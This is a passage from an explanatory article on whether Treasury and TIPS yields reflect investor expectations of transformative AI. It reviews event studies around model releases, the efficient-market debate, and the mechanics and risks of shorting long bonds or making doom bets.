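The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 is the hardest event to separate from the AI releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude four days later, and bank failures lower yields by sending investors into Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi find similar results when they leave out any single date. But leaving out 14 March doesn't remove the collapse from the longer windows, because the window for Google's Bard, released on 6 February, runs until 21 March. When they leave out any two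 or three dates, yields still fall around "faster" releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer significant.

Other checks give the result more support. The falls in yields around "faster" releases remain significant at long maturities when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the random dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. Yields also fell around "faster" releases in each of three separate periods, though each period had few releases. In the paper's 2025 version, the results were much stronger for 2023 than for 2024.

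#### Falls that begin before the release

Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. In Björkegren's estimates for 30-year Treasuries, about 70% of the fall around closed-model releases has happened by the day before. Some testers see models early, such as the evaluation group METR, which had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But that is still later than the start of the fall, and testers are not usually bond traders. On one prediction market, the odds on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days ahead. Leaks may explain the last few days of the fall before a release, but they are less convincing as an explanation for the earlier part.

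Studies with short windows avoid much of this problem, and they also find declines. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig and his co-authors calculate that the ten-year nominal yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 releases, and by 9.0 basis points over 15 days. Christensen and Rudebusch use four estimates of the neutral real rate, which fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in three-day windows around the AI releases of the first half of the decade.

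These studies support the direction of the effect, but they aren't independent of one another, because they cover many of the same releases in the same few years. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The total, about a third of a percentage point, is far below the nearly three points in the simple model.

#### Ordinary changes in an unusual direction

The longer windows give weaker results in almost every test. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to noise, because longer windows include more unrelated news. It could also mean that part of the fall in yields is temporary or due to chance, and 30 events are too few to distinguish these explanations.

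In the September 2025 version, they also measured the size of yield changes regardless of direction. They expected larger changes than usual around releases, because investors were learning something important, but found nothing unusual. For 30-year Treasuries over the shorter window, the p-value was 0.76 for the size of the changes and 0.04 for their direction. Yields moved about as much as they do in any six weeks, but more often downwards. Either a small, steady effect or a run of coincidences could produce this pattern.

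### Which explanations fit

Several of the economic models in which AI lowers interest rates could explain the falls in yields, and the other markets that Andrews and Farboodi studied help distinguish between them.

The fiscal explanation, that faster growth makes government debt safer, fits the evidence poorly. If investors had become less worried about default, credit default swaps on American debt should have become cheaper, but the price of five-year swaps hardly moved even as five-year Treasury yields fell. Safer debt might mainly reduce the term premium, and PIMCO attributes about half the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium. But around "faster" releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, where the state of public finances decades from now should matter least.

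Extra saving by the rich can explain the moves in yields only if AI news makes investors richer. But neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, moved unusually around either kind of release. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because share prices vary so much that a gain of a few percent could go unnoticed.

Workers' fear of losing their wages fits more of the evidence. It would lower real yields, including short-term ones if people expect to lose their jobs soon, and it would not affect default swaps. It could also explain the difference between closed and open models, if investors think closed models will concentrate the gains in a few companies. Farboodi mentioned job losses and inequality as possible reasons in her interview with MIT Sloan, but said she had no specific evidence for either. Ordinary households are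 also unlikely to rearrange their savings two weeks before a model comes out, so professional investors would have to anticipate their behaviour.

Expectations about the Federal Reserve could produce the same pattern at short maturities. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that the Fed could keep real rates lower for a time if AI holds down inflation, as Warsh and Miran think. But nearly all these releases came before Warsh or Miran could act on that view.

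Coincidence is also still possible. Workers' fear is the most promising of the economic explanations, but mostly because the others have clearer problems.

### What this means for a short position

Björkegren's estimates imply that an investor who shorted $100,000 of 30-year Treasuries to profit from AI progress would have lost about $3,300 in the six weeks around the average closed release and gained about $2,400 around the average open one, assuming a duration of 19. Shorting TIPS would have reduced the loss around closed releases, because TIPS yields fell only about half as much.

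A short position in bonds could still have made money overall. PIMCO, which sells bond funds and so has a reason to favor this result, tracked the real interest rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting five years ahead. From January 2023, the rate fell by about one percentage point on the 43 days when companies released major models and rose by about two points on all other days, for a total rise of about one point. A short seller would have lost money on the release days, when the bet was expected to profit, and gained more from other news.

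Shorting long-duration bonds could still be profitable if investors came to expect transformative AI, since no release in the sample changed expectations nearly that much. In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance of transformative AI by 2043 from 20% to 45% adds two percentage points to the 30-year real rate, about 20 times the typical fall around a release. Workers' demand for safe assets, or whatever else has lowered yields so far, might be strong enough to offset the effect of small changes in AI expectations but not of one that large.

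The event studies can't test this, and their data end in December 2025, before the AI sell-offs of autumn 2026. A short seller who accepts the results has to believe that the same kind of progress that has so far lowered yields will eventually make them jump, and needs enough cash to cover losses until then.

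## Whether bond prices reveal what investors believe about AI

The event studies measure how yields change around particular dates. In their original forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on the level of yields instead. They inferred from low rates that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon, and that people who did expect it soon should therefore doubt their forecasts.

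Because of the joint hypothesis problem, inferring investors' beliefs about AI from bond prices requires both the right pricing model and an efficient market. The pricing model could be wrong, since rates stay low under fast AI progress in some models, but most of the people who replied to the post in 2023 disputed that the market is efficient.

### The case for efficiency

Chow and colleagues claim that an efficient price is the best available forecast, not that it will turn out to be right. They reason that anyone who thinks a bond is too expensive can keep selling until the price looks right. In one of their two examples, investors seem to have worked out which company was responsible for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger before officials had released anything definitive. In the other, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in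 1954, while shares in the producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence research institute RAND, used those prices to identify lithium as the bomb's secret ingredient in a paper that RAND's leaders suppressed.

Both examples are very different from pricing a 30-year bond, because the investors were choosing among a few companies and guessing at facts that already existed. Some people knew those facts and may have traded on them, whereas nobody in 2023 knew when transformative AI would arrive.

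The argument about the amount of money at stake is stronger. The $1 trillion estimate covers only long Treasury bonds, but if real rates are wrong, every other asset is mispriced too, because investors use real rates to value future income of any kind. It would be surprising if professional investors had overlooked that much money.

The post also used yields to forecast growth, while warning that this took a simple regression far too seriously. The ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain, which implied annual growth of 2.6% and 0.7% over the next decade. The later cross-country data support a growth gap of only about 0.7 percentage points between the two countries.

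Several readers thought the Covid-19 pandemic was a better test of whether markets anticipate unfamiliar events. In the replies to Chow and colleagues, one defender of the market noted that American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, about three weeks before most of the public understood what was coming. Critics answered that someone had made the case for worrying on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January. Another reader had agreed with the critics until learning that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. This suggested that investors had been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally. Even if the critics were right, investors were less than a month late, which matters little for a 30-year bond unless the change its price should reflect is also over within a month.

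Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long argued that it is likely to kill everyone, drew a different lesson from the pandemic. In his view, someone who foresaw it would still have had trouble predicting real interest rates, because share prices crashed and then soared, the Federal Reserve intervened, and high inflation followed. The people he knew who made money had bought options that gain value when markets fall or become volatile, so they had to predict only that other investors would soon be alarmed. Shorting TIPS because of AI requires a much longer chain of predictions. Traders therefore face the joint hypothesis problem too, since even a trader who is sure about AI has no clear reason to correct the price without confidence in the pricing model.

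### Whether traders have thought about it

Bond prices can contain information about AI only if investors have traded on it. One reader of the post by Chow and colleagues called it a trap for people who treat market prices as slightly mystical. The reader argued that trading firms' internal messages would contain nothing about how AI timelines affect interest rates, and that the few traders who had considered the question would control too little money to affect prices.

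Someone who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed part of this in the replies, saying that nobody in those markets was talking about AI causing a massive increase in growth. The trader added that bond prices rarely reflect even known events, such as a contentious Italian election, more than a year or two ahead.

In a comment summarising their answers to the critics, Chow and colleagues pointed out that the fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within six to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to between 30% and 50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But both are best known for buying technology companies, not for shorting government bonds. These examples show that some investors with a lot of money had thought about AI, but not that anyone had applied those thoughts to interest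 rates.

This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023. Federal Reserve governors have since given speeches about AI and interest rates, and PIMCO has published research on how bonds respond to new AI models. But these discussions mostly concern moderate growth, data-centre borrowing and lost jobs. They don't show that bond investors have put a probability on 30% growth, let alone on extinction.

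Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the post added little even if its reasoning was correct. He argued that most people don't expect AGI within 30 years, so naturally the market doesn't either, and anyone who already knew they disagreed with most of humanity learned nothing new from bond yields. The reply was that prices reflect the views of the best-informed traders rather than majority opinion, because those traders have the most to gain and so trade the most, as may have happened with lithium. This is a good answer in general, but it depends on the best-informed traders being able to profit from what they know.

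### Winnings that come too late

A reader of the LessWrong copy of an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who admitted to knowing little about finance, expected markets to be efficient at comparing shares but not at setting interest rates. A trader who correctly picks one company over another earns a bonus, but the reader argued that no analyst earns anything by finding out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. If doom were likely, the useful advice would be for clients to stop investing and spend their money, and fund managers don't make a living by saying so.

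A fund that shorted bonds could still profit if yields rose before transformative AI arrived. But Jakob, a forum member, noted in the discussion of the post by Chow and colleagues that this is a bet on when other people will recognise that AI is near. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2036. If other investors see it coming in 2031, the short seller has five years to spend the profits, but if they see it coming only a week ahead, the profits are worthless because the short seller will soon be either dead or so rich that the money makes no difference.

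In ordinary markets, traders who know that a price will rise in a year buy now, and traders who anticipate those purchases buy even earlier. This works only if the final buyer values the money. If the payoff comes only after money has lost its value, the last buyer should pay nothing, so the one before should pay nothing either, and so on back to the present, which leaves nobody with a reason to buy early. An investor who understands this will spend more instead of trading, but one person's spending can't move the interest rate. A billionaire who spent an extra $100 million a year would withdraw the equivalent of 0.0006% of privately held Treasury debt, as estimated by Chow and colleagues. Yields would rise only if a great many savers did the same.

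In this theory, the expectation of AI raises interest rates a lot only if money will be nearly worthless after AI arrives, which would also make the winnings from betting on higher rates nearly worthless. If money kept its value, traders would have a reason to bet early, but rates would rise much less.

Yudkowsky made the same argument about extinction. Markets forecast well when everybody will later agree on what happened, because a trader who foresaw it gets paid. Everyone would agree that an asteroid was approaching, but he doubted they would ever agree, years in advance, that AI was about to kill them. For a professional trader who bets on doom, "if you're right, you're dead and not paid", and if you're wrong, you lose your job. On this view, low yields show only that traders don't expect a general panic about AI in the next few years, and yields would be the same whether or not AI was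 going to kill everyone in 2030.

Chow and colleagues replied that this reasoning would rule out ever betting against a market, because every trade against a mispriced asset needs the price to be corrected eventually. That reply works for most assets. A company's accounts or an election result eventually settle the dispute whatever investors believed beforehand, and an owner of shares can also wait for the dividends. But the reply doesn't work for a bet on extinction, because nothing comparable would settle it in time for anyone to collect.

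The post accepts that the market might never correct itself if humanity were wiped out overnight. Its better reply is that relying on this requires two beliefs, that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly and that markets are very bad at absorbing information. Another reader thought it more likely that growth would speed up first, along with visible dangers such as wars or terrorism involving AI. Yields would then rise while money was still useful, and traders would have a reason to act even earlier. Jakob answered that the objection works even if AI isn't sudden. AI might be about ten years away and the world might still notice only one to three years ahead, which would make the bet unattractive for most of the decade.

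Low yields are reasonable evidence against a future in which AI visibly transforms the economy for several years before money loses its value, but very weak evidence against a sudden catastrophe.

### The size of the bond market

Even traders who expect to be paid in time may not have enough money to move yields. Holmes, a product director with an interest in prediction markets, was initially sympathetic to the post because he considers bond markets more sophisticated than stock markets. But he argued that conviction about transformative AI spreads slowly, because the case for it involves many steps of reasoning, and that moving government bonds requires a huge amount of capital. If people with strong views about AI manage far less than $100 billion, he argued, they will find better opportunities elsewhere before they get to long-term bonds. $100 billion is about 0.6% of the $17 trillion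 in Treasury debt. Borrowing or futures could make the position several times larger, but a war, an election or a recession could then more easily wipe it out before transformative AI arrived.

Prices have stayed wrong before because investors bet too little money against them. Yudkowsky cited the 2008 financial crisis, which a few traders foresaw. Those traders made fortunes, but they didn't have enough money to shift the wider market before the crisis came.

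Many of the largest owners of bonds are also unlikely to sell. Pension funds buy long bonds to match pensions they will owe decades from now. One reader thought it might be close to illegal for such a fund to ignore its obligations after 2045 on the grounds that the world would probably have ended by then. Banks hold government bonds partly because regulators require it. Trading firms could in theory bet against bonds. But when Jane Street was mentioned as a firm full of people who know the AI arguments, a reader replied that nobody there makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. A trader who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

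The hedge fund trader thought the Federal Reserve would keep the bet from paying off anyway. If yields jumped because of a boom expected ten years later, expensive borrowing would damage the economy in the meantime. The Fed would respond by cutting its short-term rate and, if necessary, buying bonds, which it can do without limit.

This argument is persuasive if only traders have changed their minds, but much less so if ordinary savers have too. In the Ramsey account, yields rise because people want to spend more now, which would push up consumer prices and give the Fed a reason to raise rates. The Fed could keep rates low for a while, but only by accepting more inflation. Bond prices may therefore fail to reflect what a handful of investors believe about AI, but they should reflect a change of mind among savers in general.

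### Whether people facing doom would spend more

Savers might not react to the prospect of extinction as the theory predicts. Some readers of the post found it implausible that people would run down their savings because of a disaster that might not happen. People who spent everything would be badly off if the world survived.

The theory doesn't require anything so extreme. Suppose a saver with γ = 1 and no impatience has enough money for 50 years of steady spending and can earn a real interest rate of zero. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years. Her best plan is to spend 82% more each year for five years and, if she survives, 9% less each year for the remaining 45. In advance, an extra dollar in the later period is worth only half as much to her, because she has only a 50% chance of being alive to spend it.

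However, she gains little from changing her plans. The benefit is equivalent to spending about 3% more in each year she expects to live. Many people wouldn't bother, particularly if they doubted the forecast. But if one saver in ten changed their plans, and all savers were equally rich, total spending would rise by about 8%. The economy couldn't produce that much more at short notice, so interest rates would have to rise. Evidence that people save less when they expect to die young suggests that at least some would respond.

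People without savings would have to borrow to spend more, and few lenders would make a large unsecured loan with most of the repayment due in 15 years or more. Some student loans come close, as one reader noted, but they aren't meant for general spending. The extra spending would therefore come mainly from people with assets to sell.

### What share prices can add

Investors who believe in fast AI may mostly buy shares, but in a separate appendix Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called the attempt to extract AI timelines from share prices "simply futile". Extinction would make shares worthless, and they also doubted that the developers of transformative AI would keep the profits. OpenAI had capped the returns its investors could earn, and a government might nationalise any company that built something so powerful. The successful developer might also be privately owned, as OpenAI was, in which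 case its value would not appear in any stock index.

Their remaining reason is that higher interest rates can outweigh higher profits, which a simple formula makes precise. If a company's profits grow at the same rate g as the economy, and risk is ignored, its share price divided by its yearly dividend is:

P/D = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, shares are worth 33 times their dividends when growth is 2%, but only 17 times when it is 5%. With γ = 1, growth makes no difference to the ratio. Growth lowers it only when γ is above one, which means an elasticity of intertemporal substitution below one. (The appendix gives this condition the wrong way round.)

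A reader who had proposed semiconductor shares as a measure of AI expectations replied that investors could compare them with the rest of the stock market. Higher interest rates affect all shares, so much of their effect would cancel out, and chipmakers should do better than average if investors expect rapid growth. This comparison solves a large part of the problem, but it can't detect fear of extinction. It also doesn't show what chipmakers would be worth without AGI, since investors may value them highly because they expect strong sales of chips for ordinary AI products.

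Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in early 2023 shows how hard share prices are to interpret. According to rumours at the time, Microsoft would invest $10 billion and could eventually receive up to $105 billion. One reader of the appendix by Chow and colleagues noted that the market valued Microsoft at about ten times its revenue, and concluded that the deal could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to its value. Another pointed out that this multiple applies to yearly revenue, so if the money arrived over ten years, the deal would add only about $100 billion by the same method. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose by about 1%, which is within their normal daily variation. Investors might have already expected the deal, or thought that OpenAI would never earn that much.

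Chow and colleagues think share prices are a poor tool for forecasting AI, but shares could still be a good bet for someone who expects advanced AI soon.

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these difficulties by starting with capital spending by the largest technology companies. This spending is useful evidence because a company that builds too many data centres loses money. But the people who approve it run only five companies, do not set the price of Treasury bonds, and may be overconfident or afraid of falling behind their rivals.

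Their results also show why heavy AI spending and low real rates needn't contradict each other. Investors who strongly dislike risk could expect very high growth on average and still accept a low yield on safe assets to protect themselves in case the boom doesn't come.

### How much a yield can reveal

Philip Trammell took this reasoning further in his reply to Chow and colleagues, arguing that real interest rates alone can't set any upper limit below 100% on the probability investors assign to explosive growth. A small chance of disaster could offset even a large chance of a boom, because getting rich can at most reduce the value of an extra dollar to zero, while getting poor can raise it without limit.

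Under the forum post's baseline timeline with γ = 1, a 7% chance that consumption in 30 years is a tenth of what it would otherwise have been would cancel the whole three-point rise in the 30-year rate. With γ = 2, a chance of less than 1% would be enough. Both figures assume that the government would still pay its debts after such a collapse, which is doubtful. If it defaulted, the bond would offer no protection, and the chance of collapse would no longer offset the rise in the rate.

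Chow and colleagues agreed that low rates were consistent with some chance of transformative AI combined with a smaller chance of a new dark age, though one of them thought a dark age unlikely. A reader mentioned that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had put the probability of long-term stagnation at 5%. But stagnation is much milder than a 90% collapse, so that figure doesn't by itself support an offset of this size.

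Even without a possible collapse, yields are an imprecise measure of what investors believe about AI. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening within 30 years, and at 2% a year the chance is 45%, but the 30-year real rates implied by these two yearly chances differ by only about one percentage point. To tell them apart, a person would need to know very accurately what yields would be without AI.

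The chance of transformative AI implied by the current ten-year TIPS yield of 2.95% depends on what the yield would be without AI. If it would still be 2.95%, investors give transformative AI no chance. If it would be 1%, the standard model implies at least an 18% chance within ten years, and if it would be zero, at least 26%. The true figures would be higher if investors expect aligned AI, since dollars would keep some of their value for a few years after it arrives. All three no-AI yields are within the range of real yields over the past two decades.

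A smaller rise in growth is even harder to detect. If investors think there is a 50% chance that growth rises from 2% to 5% tomorrow and stays there for 30 years, the 30-year rate is about 1.2 points higher with γ = 1. It is only 0.7 points higher with γ = 0.5, which is close to the average in the cross-country regressions. In March 2026, Halperin doubted that interest rates could reveal an expectation of 5% growth, and these numbers are consistent with that doubt. Yields are much better at ruling out that investors are nearly certain of 30% growth soon.

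## What long and short bond positions pay under slow and fast AI

Even if bond yields reveal little about what investors believe, a change in those beliefs could still make or lose a lot of money. The easiest bond to do the sums with is a zero-coupon bond, which pays a single amount at maturity and nothing before then. Its duration equals its maturity. If a zero-coupon bond has T years left and its yield changes by Δy, its price is multiplied by e^(−TΔy). Each cell below gives the exact change in price, followed by the rule-of-thumb figure (duration times the change in yield):

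| Change in yield | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 1 point | +22% (+20%) | +35% (+30%) |
| Rises 1 point | −18% (−20%) | −26% (−30%) |
| Rises 3 points | −45% (−60%) | −59% (−90%) |
| Rises 6.5 points | −73% (−130%) | −86% (−195%) |

The rule of thumb fails for large moves because each further rise in yield takes a percentage off a price that has already fallen. This effect, called convexity, helps owners and hurts short sellers. If the yield on a 30-year bond is equally likely to fall or rise by one point, the owner stands to gain 35% or lose 26%, and the short seller to lose 35% or gain 26%.

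Chow and colleagues used the rule of thumb in their forum post and said that a proper estimate would have to allow for convexity. They calculated that a three-point rise in yields would cut the value of LTPZ, a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20, by 60%. Allowing for convexity, a zero-coupon bond of that duration would lose 45%. They also calculated a gain of 162% on a fund that bets against Treasuries with triple leverage. That figure needs a bigger correction because the result depends on how quickly and smoothly yields rise.

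### The owner's lopsided bet

Owning long bonds pays off in a slow world only to the extent that investors had been worried about a fast one. Suppose the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond includes an AI premium, meaning extra yield that investors demand because transformative AI might arrive. If they later rule it out, the premium disappears and the price jumps. If they instead come to expect an even chance of AI within ten years, the premium rises to 6.5 points, as in Chow and colleagues' model. The last column gives the probability of the good outcome at which the owner breaks even, if these are the only two possibilities:

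| AI premium at purchase | Investors rule out AI | Investors expect an even chance within ten years | Break-even chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −86% | 100% |
| 1 point | +35% | −81% | 70% |
| 3 points | +146% | −65% | 31% |

The first row is a problem for anyone who buys long bonds because they expect slow AI. If the market gave AI no weight, they earn only the ordinary yield when AI is slow and lose most of their money when it is fast, so they are insuring other people against fast AI without being paid a premium.

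Slow AI progress is also unlikely to become clear in a single day. More probably, years pass without fast progress, and the bond's owner collects a one-point premium as an extra point of yield each year, which compounds to the same 35% over 30 years. If progress turns out to be fast, the loss could come within weeks.

Today's AI premium is unknown. But if the low real rates of 2022 showed that investors were ignoring AI, then long bonds were a poor way to bet on slow AI at that time.

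These payoffs assume that yields rise when investors expect fast AI. In Maresca's newer model, which Marginal Revolution quoted, yields fall slightly, so if AI progress were fast, bond owners would gain a little and short sellers would lose.

### Choosing between TIPS and ordinary bonds

Investors can take the long side cheaply through exchange-traded funds. PIMCO's *ETF Quicksheet* (2026) lists LTPZ with a duration of 18.9 years and a yearly fee of 0.20% at the end of June. ZROZ, a fund of zero-coupon Treasuries with at least 25 years to maturity, had a duration of about 27.5 years and a fee of 0.15%. If yields rose three percentage points, ZROZ would lose roughly 56% of its value.

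ZROZ holds nominal bonds, so shorting it is also a bet on inflation. Shorting TIPS removes most of that bet, but the short seller owes the inflation adjustment on the bonds and so loses money if inflation is unexpectedly high, even if real yields don't move.

Neither choice removes the effects of deficits and central banks. Heavier government borrowing tends to raise both kinds of yield, which helps a short seller. A recession, or a central bank that buys long bonds to fight one, tends to lower both yields.

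The simplest way to act on a belief in fast AI is to own fewer long bonds than usual, an option Chow and colleagues mention alongside shorting. The investor gives up only the yield on those bonds, and nobody can force them out of the position. But it can't earn more than the avoided loss, and it doesn't help someone who owns no bonds.

### Shorting a fund

Chow and colleagues' first suggestion was to short LTPZ itself. The short seller leaves the sale proceeds and some extra money with the broker as collateral. Any interest on that collateral offsets part of the fund payouts and borrowing fee that the short seller owes.

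Suppose that long-term TIPS yield 3% after inflation, inflation is 2.5% and cash earns 4%. If yields don't change, the short seller loses about 1.5% of the position each year, before the borrowing fee. Over ten years that comes to about 15%, and the real yield would have to rise by about 0.8 points to offset that loss. When short-term interest rates are above long-term yields, the short seller can earn money while waiting.

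A short position also grows as it loses money. If real yields fall by one percentage point, a $100 short in LTPZ becomes a debt of about $121. A short seller who put up $50 as collateral has lost over 40% of it, and the broker may demand more or close the position. The lender can also ask for the shares back at an inconvenient time.

Chow and colleagues cited Paul Christiano's short position in 30-year government bonds. Christiano described it as a very small part of his bets on an AI boom. He thought the trade tied up money for too long and didn't allow much leverage.

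### Inverse funds and the daily reset

An inverse fund shorts bonds for its investors, who can't lose more than they put in and never have to post collateral. ProShares runs three that bet against Treasuries with more than 20 years left to maturity. Each day, TBF aims to return the opposite of an index of these bonds, TBT twice the opposite, and TTT three times the opposite. TBF charges about 1% a year, according to Pensions & Investments' *TBF* (2026). The index excludes inflation-linked bonds, so all three funds are bets on nominal yields.

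FINRA's *The Lowdown on Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Products* explains that most leveraged and inverse funds reset their exposure daily, so their returns over longer periods can be very different from the stated multiple. If the index falls by 10% one day and recovers completely the next, a triple inverse fund turns $100 into $130 and then loses a third of it, which leaves about $87 even though the index is unchanged.

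The standard approximation for this loss is m(m + 1)/2 times the square of the index's yearly volatility, where m is the multiple. A ProShares fact sheet (2025) listed the index's volatility as 12.65%. At that level, the reset costs TBF about 1.6% a year and TTT about 9.6%.

The same fact sheet shows that the index lost 1.01% a year over the ten years to March 2025. TTT, which is designed to profit when the index falls, lost 5.20% a year. An investor who correctly predicted the fall and held TTT for the whole decade would have lost about 41% of their money. *Don't Be Fooled by the ETF Label* summarises an SEC alert with a more extreme example, in which an index rose by 8% over four months while its triple inverse fund fell by 90%. The fund meant to triple the index's gains also fell, by 53%.

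The reset helps when yields rise steadily, because the fund keeps reinvesting its winnings in a larger bet. This is why the forum post's 162% could be too high or much too low. If the fund's bonds behave like an 18-year zero-coupon bond, a three-point rise pays as follows, before fees and interest:

| How yields rise by three points | Gain on the triple inverse fund |
|---|---|
| All in one day | 125% |
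| Smoothly over a few months, with no reversals | about 400% |
| Over five years, with normal volatility | about 210% |
| Over ten years, with normal volatility | about 90% |

The coupon bonds in the index would pay less than this, partly because their duration falls as yields rise. Their duration had already fallen to 15.6 years by June 2026, according to ProShares' *UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury*. TTT had only about $28 million in assets in early October, so a large investor would have to use a different investment.

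### Futures, and the danger of being early

A large investor would probably use futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price on a later date. CME Group's *Ultra U.S. Treasury Bond Futures and Options* describes a contract on Treasury bonds with at least 25 years left to maturity. Futures are cheap to trade, and their prices include the difference between the bond's yield and the cost of short-term borrowing. They expire within months, so an investor waiting for AI has to keep replacing them.

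According to CME Group's *Understanding Micro Treasury Futures*, one of these contracts gains or loses about $205 for each basis point and requires a $6,400 deposit, called the initial margin. A 31-basis-point fall in yields would use up a short seller's whole deposit, and the broker would ask for more money well before that. CME also lists a contract on the 30-year yield itself, whose value changes by $10 per basis point. It has no convexity, so a short seller's gain per basis point doesn't shrink as yields rise.

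The index's volatility gives a rough idea of how long a short seller can expect to survive. With a duration of about 16, volatility of 12.65% corresponds to yearly yield changes of about 0.8 percentage points. If yields move randomly by that much, there is about a one in six chance that they will fall by 31 basis points at some point in the first month, and a nearly 70% chance that they will do so within a year. An investor who sets aside about $27,000 per contract can survive a fall of roughly one percentage point, but a fall that large is still more likely than not at some point in five years.

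So the leverage that makes futures attractive is mostly unusable for this bet. Chow and colleagues warn in their post that yields may fall before they rise, and that the investor may be unable to keep the position open. Someone who expects AI in 2032 could run out of collateral in 2028 and lose the money even if they are right about AI.

A fixed-rate mortgage avoids this. The borrower has in effect sold a long bond to the bank, and gains if interest rates rise because the payments stay the same. If rates fall, an American borrower can usually refinance, and the bank can't demand more collateral as long as the payments arrive. One reader replying to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a forum post that disputed Chow and colleagues' conclusions, said that many investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon liked cheap 30-year mortgages for this kind of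 reason. He said their main bet was on AI shares, because they expected better returns from those than from betting on interest rates.

### Three ways AI could arrive

A short seller who can hold the position through all this still needs yields to rise while money is worth having, which depends on how AI develops.

If transformative AI arrives gradually, investors see it coming. Suppose someone shorts $100 of 30-year zero-coupon bonds in 2026, and in 2031 faster growth convinces investors that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years. If interest rates then rise by 6.5 percentage points, the bonds, which have 25 years left, lose about 80% of their price. The short seller has made about $70 after carrying costs and has years to spend it. Maresca (2025) thinks an early rise is plausible, and argues that changing beliefs could push up interest rates well before any technological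 breakthrough.

Now suppose that aligned AI arrives in 2031 without warning and growth jumps to 30%. In the standard model with γ = 1, long-term real yields would jump to about 31%, the bonds would lose almost all their value, and the short seller would make nearly the full $100. These winnings would be worth having if the short seller collected them quickly, although critics of the bet usually assume they would be worthless. At first, people would be only about as rich as they had been the day before, and a dollar would lose less than a quarter of its value to its owner in the first year.

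Collecting gains on a short position might be difficult, because exchanges would have to stay open and the losing side would have to pay. TTT gets nearly all its exposure through contracts with seven banks, and more than a third of it from Goldman Sachs alone. Those banks would owe enormous sums just as the economy was changing abruptly. If AI made everyone rich within days instead of years, the money would be useless anyway, as in Andrews and Farboodi's "post-scarcity" economy.

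A short position in long bonds pays nothing if AI arrives suddenly and kills everyone. Yudkowsky expects something like this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that he mainly expects growth of 5% a year until everyone drops dead within seconds. Bond prices would not fall in anticipation, and the short seller would pay carrying costs until the end.

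Owners of long bonds avoid a loss in this case too, because their bonds keep their full price until the last day and nobody is alive afterwards to bear a loss. The 86% loss in the earlier table therefore hurts them only if yields rise while people can still use their savings.

Suppose a short position makes $70 if yields rise early enough, costs $15 over ten years if AI progress is slow, and has no meaningful effect if AI arrives too suddenly for the investor to collect. An investor who gives transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years breaks even if yields rise early in about 21% of the cases where it arrives by then. An investor who gives it a 20% chance needs yields to rise early in about 86% of those cases. These figures leave out risk and everything else that moves bond prices, and they assume the same $70 gain for both investors, but they suggest that doubts about timing should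 worry the second investor much more than the first.

### Bets that pay the believer first

A person who expects a sudden catastrophe can avoid the timing problem by getting paid now and paying the other side later if the world still exists. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. In 2024, Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo, two members of the effective altruism community, made a larger one.

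Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Grilo planned to send the money to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

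Colbourn breaks even if the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 is 50%, ignoring what the money could earn in the meantime. The bet is also a loan on which the amount owed doubles in about three years and eight months, a real interest rate of 21% a year. A yearly extinction risk of about 19%, compounded continuously, would justify that rate. Adding the arrival hazard to a bond yield uses the same arithmetic, but here the two sides had to agree on a rate without a market.

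Other forum members told Colbourn that he had agreed to a bad rate, since an ordinary €10,000 loan might cost about €15,000 to repay after four years. He replied that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but a fall in its price could force him to sell. He also wanted the publicity, and believed that €10,000 would do more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €19,000 at the end of 2027. Because he accepted the rate partly for publicity, it is poor evidence of how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

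Grilo's main risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay. He assumed he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, so he needed about a 60% chance of being paid, and he thought his chances were better than that. But someone who expects the world to end before a payment is due has little reason to keep €20,000 available for it.

Colbourn was willing to bet as much as $250,000, and several people offered to take the other side, but guaranteeing the repayment proved difficult. Collateral would protect the lender but make the bet pointless for Colbourn, who would do better to give €20,000 to PauseAI straight away than to lock it up until 2027. A house would work better as security because he could go on using it, but he had heard that a court might not enforce such a contract.

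## How the bet has fared since January 2023

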